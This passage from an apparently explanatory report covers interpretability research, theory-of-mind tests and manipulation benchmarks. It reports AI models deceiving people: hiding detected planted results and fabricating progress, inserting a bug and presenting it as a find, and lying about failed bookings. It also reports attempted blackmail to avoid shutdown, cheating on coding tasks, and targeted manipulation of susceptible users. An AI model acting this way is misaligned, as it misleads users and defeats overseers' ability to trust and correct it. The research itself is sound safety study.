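The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and Haiku correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned something more general than the answers to a list of sums.

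But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process. People use requests for an explanation as a quick check of understanding, but here the model described a correct method that it had not used. An assistant that explains well why a message is manipulative may likewise have detected the manipulation in some other way, in which case its explanation would be a poor guide to which messages it will miss.

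Nikankin and colleagues similarly found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each important neuron responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made the answers that fitted it more likely. The example of 36 + 59 shows that simple rules can together produce an exact answer if each makes up for what the others miss. It is hard to tell whether they do this for a given task without tracing them. Both studies examined answers that models gave without written working, so they provide little evidence about the limits of current models on long calculations.

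### How a model tracks what a character believes

To recognise a deception, a system has to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how three open models do this in very short stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what Bob believes the cup contains.

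The researchers found that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", its activity also holds the labels for Carla and the cup. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the place where both labels match and retrieves the label of the drink, which is "second". It then looks back again, using that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

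To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla fills the cup first, with tea. They then copied the model's activity at the final token into the same place in the original run. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the result depended on which layer they copied.

| Copied activity | What it should contain | Answer about the original story |
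|---|---|---|
| None | | Coffee |
| Layers 34 to 52 | The label "first drink" | Beer |
| After layer 56 | The word "tea" | Tea |

"Beer" is the most informative result because it is wrong for both stories. The model would give that answer only if the copied activity represented "the first drink" and the model then looked up that drink in the original story. When the researchers copied activity from the later layers, the answer changed to tea in all 80 cases. If a story includes a statement that one character can see another's actions, the model adds another label linking the two characters and uses it to update what the observer believes.

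Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results show how the model succeeds but not how often. The mechanism is also general, and a model could use the same kind of labels to track which drawer holds which tool. Detecting deception requires tracking who saw what, but these stories state that information, and none of the characters is trying to mislead anyone.

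### Harmfulness, deception and intent

Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal signal tended to make them refuse without changing whether they classified the request as harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal, so the model complied with requests it still classified as harmful.

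The Jacobian lens has revealed similar gaps. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other option. The lens showed a strong "BUT" at that point, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. When the researchers started the answer with a factual error or a plainly wrong account of someone else's preference, the model argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

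In a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5, another AI system gave it fabricated search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results. The model had correctly identified the results as planted, but it didn't tell the user. It left them out and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead.

The lens also shows such words when the model itself is deceiving. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a security flaw in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A monitor that looked only for the word "fake" therefore could not distinguish a deception that the model has detected from one that it is about to commit.

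*Verbalizable Representations* also describes a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the activity associated with about 30 words that indicated awareness of a test. The model now said that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 per cent).

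The words "leverage" and "blackmail" were not evidence of a settled intention, because the unmodified model never acted on them. The intervention is stronger evidence, and it indicates that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only cause, since most modified runs still ended in a refusal, with the model reasoning, for example, that blackmail is wrong in any situation.

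The researchers also studied a model that an earlier team had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers, and essentially none in a comparison model without this training. But the words already appeared after the first stage of training, so they may partly reflect knowledge about cheating as well as a disposition to cheat. At that stage, the model had read documents describing ways to cheat but had not yet been rewarded for cheating.

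Training can also make a model use a concept more. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. Its behaviour improved even in uninterrupted tasks, where the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". When the researchers removed the activity for these concepts, most of the improvement disappeared.

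### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before. The table applies their scheme to the findings above.

| Kind of understanding | What the model has | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One representation that unites many appearances of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge; the harmfulness of a request |
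| State of the world | Connections between concepts that represent particular facts, and that it updates as things change | Dallas is in Texas; Carla believes the cup contains coffee |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces many memorised facts | The last-digit rule in addition, in part |

Haiku's addition only partly reaches the highest level, because it has memorised the sums of single digits. Grokking is a clearer case. A network memorises its training examples and then, after a long period without apparent progress, abruptly starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a list with a rule. Prediction can therefore lead to simpler mechanisms even when a network has no need to teach anyone, though this is not guaranteed.

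Beckmann and Queloz stress that simple heuristics still operate alongside the more advanced mechanisms, as the shortcut did in the Dallas example. They recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task, rather than how much it understands overall. To understand manipulation, a model would need a concept of it, a record of what the people involved know and want, and some principle that separates it from honest persuasion. The studies above provide evidence that models have related concepts, such as harmfulness and fraud, and keep records of simple beliefs. None identifies a mechanism for the principle.

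### Reading single neurons

Researchers began studying features because single neurons, the basic computing units of a network, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage that also caused problems in the taxi network. To separate the overlapping concepts, researchers trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as features. Any flaws in the second network affect what they find.

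*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata published in October 2026, argues that the field gave up on neurons too soon. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B split each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activity. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The new figure depends on how much weak activity is counted and what is treated as a single job, and Cammarata advises against relying on its exact value.

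*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well short descriptions could predict the activity of neurons in a related model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. These judgments were right 95 per cent of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that nearly fits the description. The model being studied also relied mostly on its strongest neuron activations. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent at each step raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

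Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron responded to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The "John" neuron also shows that a readable neuron need not represent a concept in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, because it doesn't distinguish the program from the Gospel writer.

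Readable neurons could make safety work easier, since they require no second network and no labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead, so a model could fail every question about a subject and still contain the answers.

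Even if each neuron is readable, people may not be able to follow thousands of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, do not clearly avoid this difficulty. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the features from sparse autoencoders.

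### Whether researchers find what they look for

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

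Some of the findings above meet this standard well. The theory of lookbacks predicted the answer "beer", which someone who expected only that the model tracks beliefs would have had no reason to predict. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before they intervened on them. In the Spanish experiment, the same swap changed some answers but not others, so it did not simply push the model towards French. The words that the lens shows during safety tests are weaker evidence on their own, because an analyst can pick the striking ones from a long list at many points in a text. The comparison with a model that had not learned to cheat and the blackmail intervention both help address this problem.

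Selection bias remains a problem. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successes. The other prompts may involve similar mechanisms that the tools missed, or quite different ones. The tools are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words.

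A method that expresses a model's activity in words will favour concepts that people already have words for. The original lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and the part of the activity it could express never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. If prediction has given models opaque understanding, much of it could be in the remaining activity. Anthropic's researchers also warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, just as it continues a Spanish text, without relying on anything the lens can show.

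## Tests of whether models recognise intent and manipulation

Researchers also give models cases and score their answers to test whether the models recognise manipulation. The researchers first have to decide which cases are manipulative.

### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

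A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward, or lower its loss, during training. For example, a video recommendation program rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to draw people into long series, because viewers are reluctant to abandon a series after watching several hours of it. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may never learn that influencing people raises its reward or lowers its loss.

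Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition separates systematic patterns from accidents and does not require the system to be conscious. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that leaves it out also covers a system that uses a harmful tactic once by chance.

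Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it and does not accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but notes that relying on it sometimes backfires. A person who hears "everyone else on your team has already signed" may recognise the pressure and still give in.

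Harm is the most disputed of the four. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and which changes are for the worse. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change it. Some regard this as beneficial manipulation, while others object that it bypasses deliberation. Some researchers avoid the dispute by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that teaches mathematics by changing what its students believe.

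People can manipulate others with true statements. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane truthfully tells you about recent plane crashes. Checking the facts would not reveal the manipulation, which lies in the speaker's reason for mentioning the crashes.

### Labels that miss the best manipulation

Developers often build a detector by having people label examples and training a model to predict the labels. This works well when people can recognise what they are labelling. But covert manipulation succeeds by escaping people's notice, so the labellers may miss it too.

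Suppose 100 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. Labellers flag the 60 in which the manipulation is obvious, but they mark the other 40 as honest because the manipulation is too subtle for them to notice.

| Detector | Obvious cases caught | Covert cases caught | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labellers | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Recognises all manipulation | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 96% |

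According to the labels, the better detector raises 40 false alarms. Further training on the same labels would teach it to ignore the covert cases, so in this example predicting the labels more accurately makes detection worse. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the reporter that simulates a human observer has the same flaw.

Carroll and colleagues cite the observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. One possible explanation is that this tone fooled the people whose ratings developers used to fine-tune the models. Asking people whether a system manipulated them is also unreliable, because they may be mistaken about what it did and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

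Labels can also come from hindsight. A user may learn months later that an adviser was earning a commission. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has happened. If half of the 40 deceived people in the example eventually found out and reported it, the labels would cover 80 of the 100 manipulative conversations. A detector trained on them might recognise the remaining 20 if those conversations used similar methods. But the labels would still omit any kind of manipulation that people never discover. Someone whose preferences have changed may also approve of the change only because they now judge it by their new preferences.

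Researchers can avoid some of these problems by staging the manipulation, because they know the hidden motive from the start. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 participants asked language models for practical advice. Some of the models had hidden incentives, either harmful or beneficial to others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. It measures the effect by how far a user's beliefs shift during the conversation, so no labeller has to judge the wording.

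Honest advice also changes people's minds, so a shift in belief does not by itself establish manipulation. The shift becomes useful evidence when researchers know the speaker's incentive and can compare the result with conversations in which the speaker has none. Staged studies must avoid causing lasting harm, so they provide little evidence about manipulation that develops over months or does serious damage. They are still probably the best source of labels for short conversations.

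### Stories about false beliefs

Much of the research tests what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Recognising manipulation requires this ability. In the standard false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. Someone who understands that beliefs can differ from reality will say that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

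*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 per cent, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children solve.

Kosinski later made the scoring much stricter. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), each task consisted of a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. A model guessing between two answers would solve one task in 256, and a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would solve 43 per cent. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent,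 again about the level of six-year-olds.

The models might still have been following the familiar plot of these stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this by making small changes that should alter the answer. In the original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic and stated that the contents were visible.

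| Version of the story | What Sam has reason to believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag, Sam reads the label | Chocolate | 99% |
| Transparent bag | Popcorn | 95% |
| Opaque bag, Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she believes told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

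The change to the bag reversed the right answer but lowered the probability of the wrong answer by only four percentage points. The model did better when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam loved eating, giving popcorn a probability of 58 per cent. But an accidental extra space in the story was enough to make chocolate more likely.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument is good, but a failure does not show which step went wrong. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories piece by piece and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is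 in it. A model could lack this common sense about objects and still reason correctly about beliefs.

People find some of these alterations hard as well. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a set of them to 757 people, who failed on half. The researchers could not tell whether people and models were following the familiar script or overlooking a physical fact such as transparency. If people who have a theory of mind can fail these tests, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one than Ullman supposed.

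### What people mean, and what they know

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on tests of false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas and stories involving misdirection. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except faux pas. Understanding hints is close to the skill an assistant needs to interpret requests. For example, a friend who stands by a closed window and says it is a bit hot probably wants you to open it.

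In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that this wasn't stated in the story, which counts as wrong on the test. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 replied that the speaker knew in only two of 349 answers.

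The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every story right. It could make the inference but had not committed to it before. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original test, where the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. Follow-up tests suggested that it tended to attribute ignorance whatever the story, so it seems to have understood the stories less well than GPT-4 despite its higher original score.

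Larger models generally do better on false-belief tests. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two possible locations of an object. Accuracy averaged 56.4 per cent, and the best models reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. Larger models usually predict text better, so this gives some support to Sutskever's view. But training on more text also improves prediction, and it had no clear effect on accuracy in this test. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

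Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief when a passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the" than with "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people fell within the range for the models, so exposure to language could explain people's tendency. But no model was as sensitive as people were to whether John had been present when the book moved, so the statistics of language, at least as these models had learned them, accounted for only part of what people do.

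### Newer models on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which can all reason in writing before they answer. Ullman's examples had been public for years and could have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new stories on the same principles.

The models did well on most of the tests. With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on every version of the mislabelled container. Without it, Claude sometimes made the old mistake of assuming that a character believes the label. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but when the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and gave the right explanation. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning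 makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

Nearly all the models still failed on two kinds of altered story. In one, someone moves an object between transparent containers while its owner is out. In the other, the object sits on top of the containers, so its new position is visible as soon as the owner returns. GPT-5 got half marks on the first kind and zero on the second, and the other models scored zero on both. In one story, Lin moves Adu's flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

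That looks like using a familiar plot as a shortcut. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. But there were only two stories of each kind, and Strachan and colleagues' results suggest that some people might not give the intended answer.

GPT-5 has also relied on published results where they did not apply. In an experiment reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it had to predict how ordinary people would answer a false-belief question with four containers. It predicted that 80 to 85 per cent would choose the original container, but only 59 to 71 per cent did. About half of its reasoning traces mentioned research findings, mostly from simpler tests with two containers. Predicting who will fall for a trick also requires predicting people's mistakes, and knowing the correct answer does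 not help much with that.

Researchers also dispute what a pass means. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argue that researchers should rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as they do when they test animals. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that much the same components of a model respond to a false belief, an outdated photograph and an outdated copy of a variable in a computer program. This rules out simple memorisation of the Sally story, but it also means a model can pass without a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. For safety, it matters more whether the mechanism works in unfamiliar cases.

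### Stating what someone knows and applying it

In all these tests, the model can tell from the question that somebody's beliefs matter. An assistant in an ordinary conversation has to realise this for itself. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is aware of the mould, and the second is whether she will pay or report it. The model is then told that she paid, and the third question is whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

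| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models nearly always said that Mary didn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it, or called her unreasonable for paying. Scores well below 50 per cent mean that a model was making a consistent mistake instead of guessing. It was judging Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that her neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

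The models could often apply the knowledge when reminded of it. When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the first question, its score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on the second question and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on the third. Telling the model to think step by step raised the scores only to 77.2 and 39.4 per cent. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and it reached only 42.2 per cent on the third question.

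The design of the test probably exaggerates the gap. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100 per cent. This may be why Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, appears to understand awareness so well but predicts behaviour so badly. Stories in which Mary had seen the mould would have exposed such a bias, as Kosinski's true-belief stories did. The third question is also ambiguous, since a model could take it to be about whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

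Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, looked for a similar gap in action. They distinguish literal theory of mind (reporting what others know) from functional theory of mind (acting on it). Several AI agents share a simulated house, see different things and can send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent has to tell its partners what they need to know and can't see. The researchers included a task only after checking that agents could complete it when they had all the information. After each attempt, they asked the agents what the others knew. The table gives average success rates for four of the seven models.

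| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: reporting | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model succeeded in all three attempts at any of the hard tasks. But a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, would succeed three times in a row on only about one in 8,000 tasks. The researchers also made the hard tasks with a process that built new tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low scores for acting. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they reported correctly. The results therefore show that a model's accuracy at reporting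 can differ from its accuracy at acting, but not that models always report better than they act.

The gap may also be closing. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could produce particular beliefs in other characters through actions alone. For instance, a model could make Sally believe that her marble is still in the basket by sending her out of the room before moving it. Each task had another version in which the model only answered questions about a finished story. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about an eighth as high when it had to act. With that reduction in odds, a model that passed 90 per cent of the question versions would pass a little over half of the action versions. For GPT-5, the researchers found no significant difference.

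GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the action tasks overall and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. However, its results varied more than theirs when the setting of the same problem changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive signal for alignment. This is more likely because false beliefs are harder to create than because the models avoid deception. Creating a false belief requires controlling what someone doesn't see, and people found it harder too. A model that gets better at creating false beliefs in these tasks is getting better at deceiving people without saying anything false.

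### Tests of manipulation itself

*The Hidden Puppet Master* describes a recent surge in benchmarks for detecting manipulation and persuasion, covering deception among several agents, manipulation in dialogue, and persuasion across different media and subjects. A model's score on such a benchmark can be no more trustworthy than the benchmark's labels. If onlookers supplied the labels, a high score shows that the model notices what onlookers notice. That is useful for catching clumsy manipulators at scale, but it is little evidence that the model can detect covert manipulation.

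Other benchmarks test whether models manipulate. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 conversational scenarios and found that the models differed greatly in how much risk they posed. Another AI model acted as the judge, and the paper acknowledges that judging covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation. If the judge misses the subtlest strategies, the benchmark could rate the models that use them most skilfully as safe.

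In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models that learned to manipulate users, then tested whether GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, noticed. The judge could tell harmful answers from harmless ones when the trained model encouraged drug use or endorsed extreme political views, but it could fail to recognise the harm when the model nudged users more subtly.

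### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further to get a thumbs up rather than a thumbs down from users simulated by other language models, and nobody instructed it to manipulate anyone.

In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and who approved of answers that encouraged them. In another, users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the first group and to tell the second that their bookings had succeeded. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

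Not all users reward harmful advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

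Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If the model behaves badly with 2 per cent of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the reviewer also overlooks half of the bad conversations, the chance of finding none rises to 37 per cent. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests didn't reveal the problem either.

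The remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in safety training data, even as 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before training. In the booking setting, the model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini had not recognised this kind of manipulation, so it stayed in the data and training strengthened it.

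Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. The reasoning rarely led it to avoid the harmful behaviour.

The experiment is limited because no real people took part and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. The models were also far less capable than current ones. A more capable model might recognise more reliably that its advice was harmful, but it could also identify susceptible users from subtler cues.

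A system designed to protect the susceptible 2 per cent would have to identify them from the same short descriptions. This model used that ability to exploit them because its training rewarded approval.

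## Failures under conditions that differ from training

Developers usually test a predictor on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that such a test often can't distinguish a predictor that will work elsewhere from one that won't. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on the test.

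Suppose a predictor estimates y as ax₁ + bx₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are equal in every available example. Then any a and b that add up to 1 give perfect predictions on both the training and test data. If a new case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is a, which could be any number. If x₁ is a symptom of a disease and x₂ is something that only accompanied the disease in one hospital, the right choice is a = 1, but the available data fit every other value of a equally well.

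D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The versions did equally well on the ordinary test, but some did much better than others on stress tests, which change the inputs in ways that matter in practice.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem in which a misleading cue improves accuracy in training. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any accurate predictor would have used it. When a training procedure is underspecified, however, a sound predictor can score as well as any other, and chance may decide whether training produces it.

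### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent's goal can be underspecified too. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

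On every training level, an agent would have earned the same 10 points whether it sought the coin or the end of the level, so the reward could not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable agent can do more damage than an incapable one.

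An agent can reach a goal without pursuing it, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 40 per cent of those levels, its average score falls by 0.02 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.08 points out of 10. Few developers would notice such a small difference, yet a difference of this kind was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it wherever it was placed.

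Sometimes the right generalisation is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem. This is a mistake only if the developers cared about the shape rather than the colour, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

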